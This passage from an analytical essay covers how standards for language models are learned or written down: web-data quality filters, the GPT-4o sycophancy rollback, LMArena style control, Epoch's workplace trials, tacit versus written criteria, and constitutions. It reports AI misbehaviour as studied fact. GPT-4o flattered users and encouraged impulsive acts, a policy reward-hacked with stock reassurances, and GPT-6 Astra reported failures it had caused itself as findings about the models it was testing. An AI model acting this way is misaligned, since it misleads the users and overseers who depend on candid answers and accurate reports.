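A page with a score of 1 was always included. A score of 0.9 gave it a 42% chance, 0.8 gave 19%, and 0.5 gave less than 3%. A drop of 0.1 in score could therefore more than halve a page's chance of inclusion.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues built a replica of this filter for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and applied it to American high school newspapers, a single genre written in very different places. They collected 1.95 million articles from 2,483 schools whose newspapers used a common website template, and linked the schools to local statistics by ZIP code. They expected the filter to favour wealthier areas, whose school papers would read more like formal, professional text. The filter was indeed more likely to rate articles from wealthier areas as high quality, along with those from larger schools and from better-educated and more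 urban areas.

The filter may have scored articles from wealthier ZIP codes higher because students at well-funded schools write better articles or cover different subjects, or because it preferred one group's style. The ZIP codes can't separate these explanations. But the researchers also found that the filter's scores did not agree with other reasonable measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sites or literary prizes, which makes the scores harder to defend as a general measure of good writing.

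A written rule can be just as selective. The creators of C4, a public collection of web text, removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and other "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6% of those in White-aligned English. Anyone could read the list, but its effect on the dialect became visible only when researchers measured it.

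Quality filters remain common, though their training examples have changed. For FineWeb-Edu, a large training set from 2024, a language model rated sample pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and developers trained a classifier to imitate its ratings. A filter that selects educational pages could plausibly favour formal English too. The school newspaper results don't show whether this happens, because they come from a filter trained on different examples, but the same test would work on newer filters.

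### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

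OpenAI combines many reward signals in training, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

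An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 points lower than a candid one on the primary signal but 0.8 points higher on user feedback. If user feedback has weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering answer's advantage is

$$0.8w - 0.5(1 - w) = 1.3w - 0.5$$

At a weight of 0.2 or 0.3 this is negative, so training still discourages flattery. At 0.4 it is slightly positive, and training begins to encourage flattery. If the weight starts at 0.2, two changes that each raise it by 0.1 would pass when tested separately but fail when tested together. User feedback may also favour flattery for the reason Shapira and colleagues conjectured, since the people giving the feedback usually wrote the prompts.

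Before release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The model generally scored well on the company's evaluation datasets. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked with the model at length, which the company informally calls a "vibe check", and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The launch checks included no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh a vague unease against good test results. It released the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

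The testers could not name the problem they had noticed, but OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. The company had not turned this rule into a test, and the testers did not connect it with what they had noticed, so the rule did not help until somebody recognised that the model's behaviour violated it.

OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. One bad launch also doesn't show how far to trust testers' hunches. If testers also felt uneasy about many updates that turned out well, blocking every update that worried them would block many good ones. Comparing their verdicts on many launches with what happened afterwards would show how well those verdicts predict problems.

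OpenAI monitored the release for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on the Sunday, and started a full rollback on the Monday that took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests and a trial phase for volunteers, and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns, but the commitment to heed testers' unease probably matters more for catching faults that nobody has named yet.

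### Style control on LMArena

OpenAI's A/B test asked whether users liked a model, and LMArena ranks rival companies' models in much the same way. Its voters favour headings, lists and longer answers, so a company can climb the leaderboard by changing the presentation of its answers. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a correction, *style control*, in *Does Style Matter?*. It adds terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

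$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(r_A - r_B + \sum_k \gamma_k x_k\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are now the strengths of the two models, and each $x_k$ is the standardised difference between their responses in length, headings, bold text or lists. The regression estimates the strengths and the style effects $\gamma_k$ together. A model's adjusted rating is meant to reflect how often it would win if both responses had the same style.

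Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, while the coefficients for the three formatting features were all close to 0.03 or below. If two models were equally strong, a response one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes, an advantage of roughly 43 points on the leaderboard's scale.

Controlling for style changed several models' rankings. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models with high raw ratings, fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. It came second in the raw ranking and fifth with style control. The released version later placed 32nd. The two versions may have differed in more than style, but the size of the drop suggests that the four controlled features captured only a little of what voters liked about the experimental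 version, which was also known for its chatty tone and emojis.

In 2025, LMArena made style control, which adjusts for features such as length, the default for its ranking. The adjusted ranking is probably fairer to terse models, but it still reflects what voters like in a short encounter. Length sometimes reflects real quality, so adjusting for it can take away credit that a model deserves. Companies competing on the ranking also still have a reason to exploit whatever the adjustment omits. Similarly, Lamparth and colleagues found that penalising length made a policy more confident and less accurate.

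### Benchmark rank and the standard at work

People who have to publish or build on an answer look at it more closely than a voter does. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job* (February 2026), a researcher judged an article that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from data he supplied. He said it looked acceptable on the surface but was "off" in many ways, from style to factual accuracy, and he would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

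In October, Epoch ran a larger trial in which it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores each model by the share of rubric items it met, using the items on which Epoch would assess an employee. At 100%, Epoch would be content to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

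The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that called for judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean and simple one. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs could not return an answer, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. The cluttered chart is a mistake of taste, which is hard to specify. A researcher could easily explain the token mistake, but few would think to warn a colleague about it in advance.

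*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, reported results for six newer models, again graded by hand. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

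Benchmark rank predicted these scores poorly. Epoch also publishes an index that combines many benchmarks. In October, GPT-6 Astra tied for first on that index and Fable 5.1 ranked lower, but the two scored the same on Epoch's tasks. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly level on the index, where Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). But GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points behind Fable 5.2.

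With so few tasks, one or two unusual results could account for much of that gap, and other employers might rank the models differently. Epoch also dropped a basic charting task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This makes sense for a test of what remains to be automated, but it lowers the average, so the scores do not measure the share of Epoch's work that models can do. Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% does not mean a model is two-thirds of the way to doing the work, because it may have met the easier items.

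Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. If developers replace raters with a language-model judge that has this bias, it would reward work with the same faults as its own. The bias may arise even if the model doesn't recognise its own work, because a model that can't tell a cluttered chart from a clear one will make the same mistake when drawing a chart and when grading it. Developers could test this by having the model grade similar work from other models without saying who made it. If it also prefers that work to the human version, a poor grasp of the standard is the likelier explanation.

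## Comparing a learned standard with its best written version

A designer at Epoch could probably explain what was wrong with the models' cluttered chart after seeing it. It is harder to say whether anybody could write down enough such explanations in advance to replace the designer's judgment. Spangher and colleagues measured this articulability gap in many tasks by comparing the best written criteria they could find for each with a model trained directly on people's judgments.

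Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts covering 42 tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgments come from decisions people made for other reasons, such as accepting a paper, merging a code change or upvoting a story, rather than from labelling done for the study. The total of 317 million judgments is less impressive than it sounds, because all but 16 million come from vote counts and engagement figures such as likes on tweets. Comparisons between fields use the 28 tasks for which the team had all the models it needed.

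### Three predictors

The first predictor uses only programs, which check things like the length of a text or whether a code change makes a failing test pass.

The second adds written criteria, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning" for stories. A language-model judge scores each text on each criterion, and a small trained model combines the scores. This favours the written criteria more than just giving a judge a rubric would, because the combining model learns from people's judgments how much each criterion should count.

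The third, the *full model*, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the team trained on the texts themselves. One version also takes the criterion scores as input, and the team reports whichever version does better.

The measure of success is again AUC, the chance of ranking a text that people favoured above one that they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the full model's success that the written version matches is

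$$\text{articulable share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

### Searching for criteria

A gap between a learned standard and its written version means little if the search for criteria wasn't thorough. Movva and colleagues' interpretable features recovered 67% of a reward model's gain over guessing, but a longer list might have recovered more. Spangher and colleagues combined four automatic methods of finding criteria. In one, a language model reads texts and their outcomes, proposes criteria that would explain the outcomes, then looks at the cases those criteria get wrong and proposes more. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had published in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They revised each criterion's wording, without looking at the outcomes, until the judge applied it reliably.

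For story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. To estimate what the search had missed, the team used *capture–recapture*, a method for estimating the size of animal populations. If most of the animals in a new trap already carry tags, few remain uncaught. Here, a criterion that an earlier round had already proposed counts as a tagged animal. If the last round raised AUC by $G$, and a fraction $\mu$ of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria should add at most about

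$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For example, if the last round added 0.004 and 60% of its proposals were new, the limit would be 0.006. The formula assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first. The team tested this at 30 stopping points across seven searches, and the gains after each point stayed within the limit.

However, only ten tasks have such a limit, and for some of them the limit is larger than the gap, so better criteria might close the gap completely. When the task is to predict which press releases news outlets will pick up, undiscovered criteria could add up to 0.130, but the gap is only 0.025. For jokes in a hashtag contest, the limit is 0.101 and the gap is 0.029.

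The search also had an obvious gap, since no expert wrote a rubric for the study. Experts might not have done better, because written criteria from nine experts mostly made Lin and colleagues' model less accurate, but that study was small and used a different method.

### Story upvotes and spurious features

The story task comes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas and others reply with stories. In predicting which stories were upvoted more, programs reached an AUC of 0.609, written criteria 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulable share is therefore

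$$\frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 57\%$$

Upvotes also depend on how soon readers see a story, and the text may contain clues to when it was posted, for instance if people who rush to reply first write differently. A full model can learn these clues, which would widen the gap between it and the written version for reasons unrelated to taste.

The team checked for these spurious features by scrambling the words of each text, because a criterion that still predicts the outcome on scrambled text must depend on length, vocabulary or formatting. They also checked whether each criterion still worked among texts of similar length, topic or date. A language model then judged whether each surviving criterion concerned the quality of the work. To test the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of the others. The procedure detected the mark and rejected none of 112 genuine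 criteria.

Some spurious features, such as automated notices, are easy to delete from the texts. For others, the team estimated how much of the full model's score the features could predict and subtracted that part. In the story task they subtracted the effect of 70 features, and the full model's AUC fell from 0.792 to 0.737. With the corrected figure, the articulable share is

$$\frac{0.165}{0.237} \approx 70\%$$

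Spangher and colleagues calculate their reported shares from the uncorrected score. For stories, correcting the score reduces the gap from 43% to 30% of what the full model can predict.

The corrected figure may underrate the full model. Longer stories can also be better, and subtracting the effect of length removes that difference in quality too. The calculation also compares a corrected score for the full model with an uncorrected one for the criteria. In a separate test, however, two measures of exposure, posting time and position in the thread, predicted upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model did from the text. When the team added them to the list of spurious features, the full model's contribution beyond the criteria and those features fell from 0.097 to 0.037. But when they compared only stories at similar positions, the gap shrank by only about 30%. Some gap remains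 in every version of the analysis, but its exact size is uncertain.

### Results by field

The table shows one task from each field.

| Task | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Articulable share | Full model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% | 0.737 |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% | 0.773 |
| Joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% | 0.641 |
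| Agency replies to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% | 0.733 |
| News outlets pick up a press release | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% | 0.729 |
| Asker accepts a maths answer | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% | 0.579 |
| Votes on programming answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 92% | – |

The shares use the uncorrected scores. The last column gives corrected scores for the text-only version of the full model, which scores at most 0.015 lower than the full model in these tasks.

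The articulable share is at least 85% in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Individual tasks vary more, with a gap of 28% for whether a software project accepts a code change and 26% for votes on maths answers. Even in mathematics, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answers people accepted (AUC of 0.55 or less), while criteria about clear, brief argument predicted acceptance better.

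After correction, the full model beats the written criteria in only 3 of the 13 tasks where Spangher and colleagues compared them. In one of the three, the margin is small enough to be noise; the other two are stories and citations. Spangher and colleagues say the other ten results are uninformative because the correction also removes genuine quality. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for a gap in every field comes from uncorrected scores, which may still include spurious features.

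Written criteria accounted for 85% of what the full model could predict about joke upvotes, although the team had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Programs did poorly at humour, so the criteria needed a judge that could understand a joke. The two strongest criteria were shareability and misdirection. Shareability is close to the outcome being predicted, and a judge trained on much of the internet may have learned which jokes spread even though nobody has explained why.

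Spangher and colleagues stress that what counts as articulable depends on the judge. "Tighten this paragraph" is a usable instruction for an experienced editor but nearly useless for a beginner. The written words state part of the standard and the reader has to supply the rest, so a high articulable share shows only that this judge could do so.

### Wider gaps where more people judge

The median gap in AUC was 0.047 for community votes, 0.044 for decisions by gatekeepers such as conference reviewers and forum moderators, and 0.022 for experts' selections of the best work. Across the 28 tasks, the gap tended to grow with the number of people behind each judgment (rank correlation 0.46). Spangher and colleagues link this to what the sociologist Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge, a group's shared norms that change too often for anyone to write down.

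The correlation only weakly supports this idea, because the number of judges varies mostly with the kind of judgment. One person accepts an answer, a handful review a paper and a crowd votes. Votes also depend more on exposure than prizes do.

Crowds may also mix several standards, each easy enough to state. The clearest evidence comes from posts that moderators removed from four Reddit communities devoted to longer writing. With one set of weights for all four, the written criteria reached an AUC of 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. With the same criteria but separate weights for each community, the figures were 0.696 to 0.837. Most of the apparent gap came from differences in which criteria the communities cared about. Fitting subgroups separately did not narrow the gap in eight other tasks, though, so this can't be the general explanation.

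### Texts on which the predictors disagree

The BBC story headlined "Why is Archie not a prince?" was among the site's most read. The full model had predicted an 86% chance of this, while the predictor with written criteria had predicted 10%.

On a maths question site, the full model and the criteria often disagreed about answers that gave hints. Among upvoted answers that the model rated much more highly than the criteria did, 60% gave a hint and left the rest to the asker, compared with 20% of upvoted answers that both rated highly. The criteria favoured complete derivations, so they undervalued answers that were good because they stopped early.

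It is easy to state that voters sometimes like a hint, but a criterion that rewards hints would often be wrong, because hints were also common among the answers that voters didn't favour. Somebody still has to tell a well-judged hint from a lazy one. The team tried adding descriptions drawn from these disagreements to the criteria in fifteen tasks. The gap narrowed in six of them, by at most 0.025, and grew in most of the others because the new criteria added noise.

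Novelty is a different problem, because a judge that reads one text at a time can't detect that fifty other people made the same pun. When the team asked the judge whether jokes used a cheap or overused move, it flagged 99% of them. The full model was trained on thousands of other texts from the same community. To measure how much this helps, the team gave the criteria-based predictor the outcomes of the most similar training texts. This closed 46% of the gap for citations and none of it for joke upvotes. For citations, then, much of what looked tacit was knowledge of what else the field was publishing. A written criterion could ask for work on a topic that is taking off, but applying it would require information about which topics those are.

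### What else could explain the gap

Spangher and colleagues, who stop short of calling the gap tacit knowledge, argue by elimination and tested a long list of other explanations.

| Other explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is too weak | Compare seven judges from six model families | Changes the criteria's AUC by at most 0.031 |
| The instructions are badly worded | Rewrite them for each judge | Adds at most 0.05, for paper acceptance |
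| The scores are badly combined | Try other ways of combining them | No improvement |
| The full model learned one person's taste | Test it on the choices of people it had not seen in training | Gap stays about the same |
| The full model remembers popular texts from the web | Compare texts from before and after its original training data ends | Gap no larger for the older texts |
| The full model learned passing fashions | Train on earlier years, test on later ones | Gap persists for paper acceptance (0.144) but nearly vanishes for jokes (0.007) |

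The memory test covered five tasks but not citations, because the citation data has no papers recent enough. This matters because citations show the largest gap. For example, the full model gave "Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks", a famous machine learning paper, a 96% chance of being highly cited, while the criteria gave it 30%. A model that had seen the title many times could get this right without any taste.

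Another result supports the same conclusion. The team asked the judge directly for each item's outcome, without giving it any criteria. For citations, its answers had an AUC of 0.835 alone and 0.868 when added to the written criteria, close to the full model's 0.884 in this test. Adding a holistic judgment from a model with no special training therefore closed most of the largest gap. Spangher and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no answer doesn't put the standard into words, and accept that the judge may have remembered the papers. For stories, the same approach did worse than the written criteria.

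The most informative check concerns stories. The judge wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing its votes, and the team trained a model on the descriptions alone. It reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the same stories in full and 0.665 for the written criteria. So 77% of the full model's advantage survived when the story itself was gone:

$$\frac{0.771 - 0.665}{0.802 - 0.665} \approx 77\%$$

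Words can therefore convey most of what the criteria missed, such as a story's plot and tone, and only the rest depended on the prose itself. But the model still had to learn from votes which combinations of plot and tone readers like, so it seems easier to describe a story than the standard for judging it.

The gap could also be larger than measured. The full model was small, and for stories it was still improving with more data, while the criteria had levelled off. The comparison covers only two methods at one scale, and progress on either method would change the result.

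### Choosing the best of several texts

A difference in AUC matters in practice if it changes which text a model would pick. In 16 tasks, people had chosen among several texts, such as answers to the same question, so the team could check how often each predictor's top-ranked text was one that people had chosen. The full model did better than the written criteria in 13 of these tasks. For citations, its success rate was 17 percentage points higher, and when the two predictors picked different papers, the full model's pick was the actual winner 4.4 times as often as the criteria's pick.

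Citations are an extreme case, and the one where memory and popularity are hardest to rule out. The corresponding odds were 2.1 to 1 for paper acceptance, 1.5 to 1 for story upvotes, 1.4 to 1 for accepted maths answers and 1.3 to 1 for papers that a conference selected for special presentation. A model that learned to detect exposure would also do well on this test, since the winners come from the same records.

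Even when the gap was small, the criteria could be a poor way to choose between answers. The gap was smaller for accepted maths answers than for votes on maths answers, but choosing by the criteria lowered performance by about 7 percentage points for accepted answers and 1 point for votes. When the candidates are close in quality, a slightly worse predictor will often rank a different one first.

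The evidence on AI-written text is much weaker. The team had three language models write 18 responses to each prompt, added some human ones, and ranked them all with both predictors. On average, the full model's top response ranked at about the 70th percentile by the criteria, while the criteria's top response ranked at about the 60th percentile by the full model. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria's top response was a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with plenty of escalation and payoff. The full model's was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each predictor ranked the other's top response about tenth of 22.

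Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting by written criteria loses some of the unstated preference. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes makes this plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. No person judged the stories, so readers might have preferred the ones selected by the criteria. The full model can also detect much of what the criteria measure, which alone would produce this kind of asymmetry. The team has not yet trained a policy on either predictor, which would be the real test.

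### Models trained on records of judgment

If people's past decisions contain more than anyone has managed to write down, developers can train on those decisions. Three projects from 2026 do this for research and engineering. All three call the result "taste", but they mean different things by it.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines taste as the ability to recognise and propose research that will have a large impact. Tong, Li and colleagues measured impact by citations and built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They then used reinforcement learning to train models to read both abstracts, reason about them and pick the more cited paper. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter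 model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% that GPT-5.4 scored without special training.

The accuracy held up on papers from 2025, after the training data ended, and the improvement persisted on papers published after the original models came out, so memory can't explain it. The trained models also got better at predicting which papers peer reviewers had scored higher, and at choosing between papers linked to the same academic, so they learned something more general than which names are famous. That may not be taste, because the prompt only asks which paper has more citations, and a model that was good at predicting fashion would do well. In CreativePreferences, the criteria that predict citations agree only moderately with those that predict prizes (a rank correlation of 0.47).

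Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge as the reward for a second model that proposes research ideas. After training, the second model's ideas beat those of its untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons, but three language models picked the winners, and nobody carried out the ideas. When the team used an ordinary model without citation training as the reward, the figure was 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against any language-model judge, and only 8.5 points came from what the judge had learned about citations.

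*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats taste as personal. Two PhD researchers each rated the same 2,000 AI-generated research ideas from −2 to 2 according to how much they liked them, and the team trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings. They did the same with ratings from three language models. On new requests, the first researcher's reward model put 76.6% of pairs in the order that researcher preferred, and the second researcher's model did so for 74.7%. When predicting the second researcher's preferences, that researcher's own model scored 80.0% and the first researcher's model scored 74.6%, so the two people's tastes evidently had a lot in common. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings were much worse at predicting either person's preferences, at 46–67%, though they were also given literature reviews that the other reward models were not.

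The team next trained a small model to propose ideas that each reward model would score highly, with penalties for faults such as repeating existing work. In blind comparisons with ideas from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, one researcher preferred the personalised model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other researcher did in 17 of 30. The total is 36 of 60, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. Only language-model judges made the comparisons that best test personalisation, between a model trained for the judge and one trained for somebody else. These judges preferred the model trained for them. Removing the general quality checks from the system did more damage than removing the personal reward, which suggests that a model of what one researcher likes was easy to exploit by itself.

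Neither project can show whether the preferred idea would have worked. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead define taste by results. They searched records of AI agents doing software engineering and machine-learning research for forks, points where the work could have gone in two directions and one turned out better. Some forks come from two attempts at the same task, one successful and one not. Others come from a single attempt in which the agent went the wrong way, hit a failure and changed course. They then give a model the work up to the fork and ask it to choose a direction.

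The best of the 14 models they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 59.7% of the 502 questions correctly in both orders, where guessing would again give 25%. Two human reviewers who saw what had happened next agreed with the labels in 170 of the 172 cases where they had a clear view. This confirms that the labels were right in hindsight, but not that an expert could have known the answer at the time. The models' average accuracy was 62.3% when the deciding fact was already visible and 21.0% when it only emerged after much more work. In the latter cases, the label may reflect luck as much as judgment. Letting models reason for longer made almost no difference.

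Pan and colleagues also trained a smaller model on this kind of judgment. They showed a copy of the model the better direction and had it write reasons for choosing it, then trained the model to produce the same reasoning without being shown the answer. Its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. When it advised an agent on 41 software tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%, close to the 39.0% the agent reached with perfect advice.

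This is the only one of the three projects to show that the learned judgment improved real work. But the team had found the forks in earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks, so the advice also gave the agent advance information about where the difficult decisions would come and what the options were. The experiment did not test advice that picked a direction at random at each fork, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from that information.

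## Trials of written principles: constitutions and policies

In most of Spangher and colleagues' tasks, written criteria predicted people's judgments less well than a model trained on those judgments. Developers still have reasons to write a standard down, because anyone can read it and object to it, and developers can change it without paying raters to label everything again. The practical test is whether a model that learns from the written standard behaves as the developers intended, including in situations they did not foresee.

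### Constitutional AI

In 2022 Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, a method for training a chatbot to be harmless without human labels of harm. They wrote sixteen short principles for each of its two stages. In the first, a model revises its own answers, and in the second, a model compares answers in place of human raters.

1. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to elicit harmful replies.
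2. The chatbot reads a principle drawn at random, criticises its answer in the light of it, and rewrites the answer. It does this several times.
3. Developers fine-tune a model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A language model reads a randomly drawn principle and both answers, and estimates the probability that each is the better one.
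5. Developers train a reward model on these machine-made comparisons, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, and use it in reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm. It was also less evasive, and tended to explain its objections where the older assistant had refused to engage. The rating standard had also changed, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas earlier raters had often rewarded evasion. Reward hacking still occurred, and policies trained for too long began to add stock phrases of reassurance to their answers.

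The principles left most of the standard unstated. One was to choose the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. To apply it, a model must already have some idea of how such a person talks, which it presumably learned from human writing and earlier training.

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared principles aimed at particular traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, with the single principle of doing what is best for humanity. The largest models generalised well from the single principle, producing harmless assistants that expressed no interest in power. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm. Nobody could work out from the single principle how an assistant should talk about being shut down, so the judging model must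 have supplied most of the standard it applied. This works if the model's idea of what is good matches the developer's, but the written principle gives no way to check whether it does.

### Current constitutions and specifications

Practice has since moved from short lists to long documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. It is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and used words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. The company treats the document as the final authority on its vision for Claude and tries to keep all other guidance and training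 consistent with it, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in August 2026, relies more on explicit rules. It ranks the sources of instructions to settle conflicts between them, and illustrates many of its rules with better and worse replies. OpenAI also trains its reasoning models on the text of its safety policies, so that the models can reason about a policy before they answer. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls this method deliberative alignment.

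Constitutions and policies supplement human judgment more than they replace it. OpenAI had a Model Spec when it updated GPT-4o in 2025, for example, but still used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

### Where principles conflict or are vague

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot for a paragraph telling the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve the company's IT costs. The principle "be helpful" could support writing it as requested, writing it with a warning, or explaining why the promise is risky. A model judging the answers has to pick one of these readings, and it may pick the one its own training favours.

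The request comes from Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), who searched systematically for such cases in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They started with 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests in which an assistant would have to trade one value against the other, along with versions in which the user favoured one of the values. Removing failed attempts left more than 410,000 scenarios.

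Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each scenario. For each of the scenario's two values, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing the value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then placed each model's answer on that scale. Disagreement was measured as the standard deviation of the twelve scores on whichever value divided the models more. In a subset of 300,000 varied scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

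Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement pointed to faults in a specification by having three language-model judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. In the table, a model counts as failing when most judges rated its answer non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Scenarios (1,000 in each sample) | All five models pass | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
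| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The researchers argue that if five quite different answers all break the specification, the specification is probably at fault, since a clear one should accept at least one of them. Chance can't explain the pattern. If the five models failed independently and equally often, the last row implies that all five would fail in about 0.2% of scenarios, but they all fail in 5.1%. But the cause could also be a pushy user who leads every model to break a clear rule, or judges who all misread the rule in the same way. Zhang and colleagues did find direct contradictions and ambiguous wording when they read the cases, so faults in the specification explain some of the failures, though the percentages don't show how many.

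The judges' disagreements are stronger evidence of vagueness, because all three had read the same complete document. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.42, close to that of experts comparing research reports. In the scenarios where the models disagreed most, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, and in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. Zhang and colleagues traced much of the judges' disagreement to different interpretations of the principles. Clifford and colleagues saw something similar with much shorter principles.

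Even a clear rule may not identify the best answer. In many scenarios the models took very different approaches and all of them passed. The Model Spec defined which answers were acceptable but gave too little guidance on which of those was better, which is the judgment a rater's comparison records. Where guidance is lacking, models seem to follow their own habits. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok efficiency. Some of these differences are presumably deliberate, since the companies don't share a specification.

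The scenarios were synthetic and built to cause conflict, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary conversations. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since. Developers can still use the method to find passages that need an example or a clearer definition.

### Fitting a reward to a constitution

A constitution rarely states how much weight each principle should have, even when each one is clear. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tried to make the weights visible. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 general items, unlike rubrics written for one prompt. Each item describes one behaviour, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and has a scoring scale. They split any principle that covered two opposite faults, so that a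 higher score always meant more of one behaviour.

The researchers kept 89 items, mostly those whose scores varied enough to distinguish the responses in their experiments. A language model scored a set of candidate responses on every item, then ranked the same responses using the constitution as guidance. As Hoffman did with clinicians, the researchers then found the weighted sum of the item scores that best reproduced the rankings. They used this sum as the reward.

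Sycophancy was hard to score because praise may be deserved. The grader therefore got a new response to the same request with the user's opinion removed, and checked whether the model's assessment had changed.

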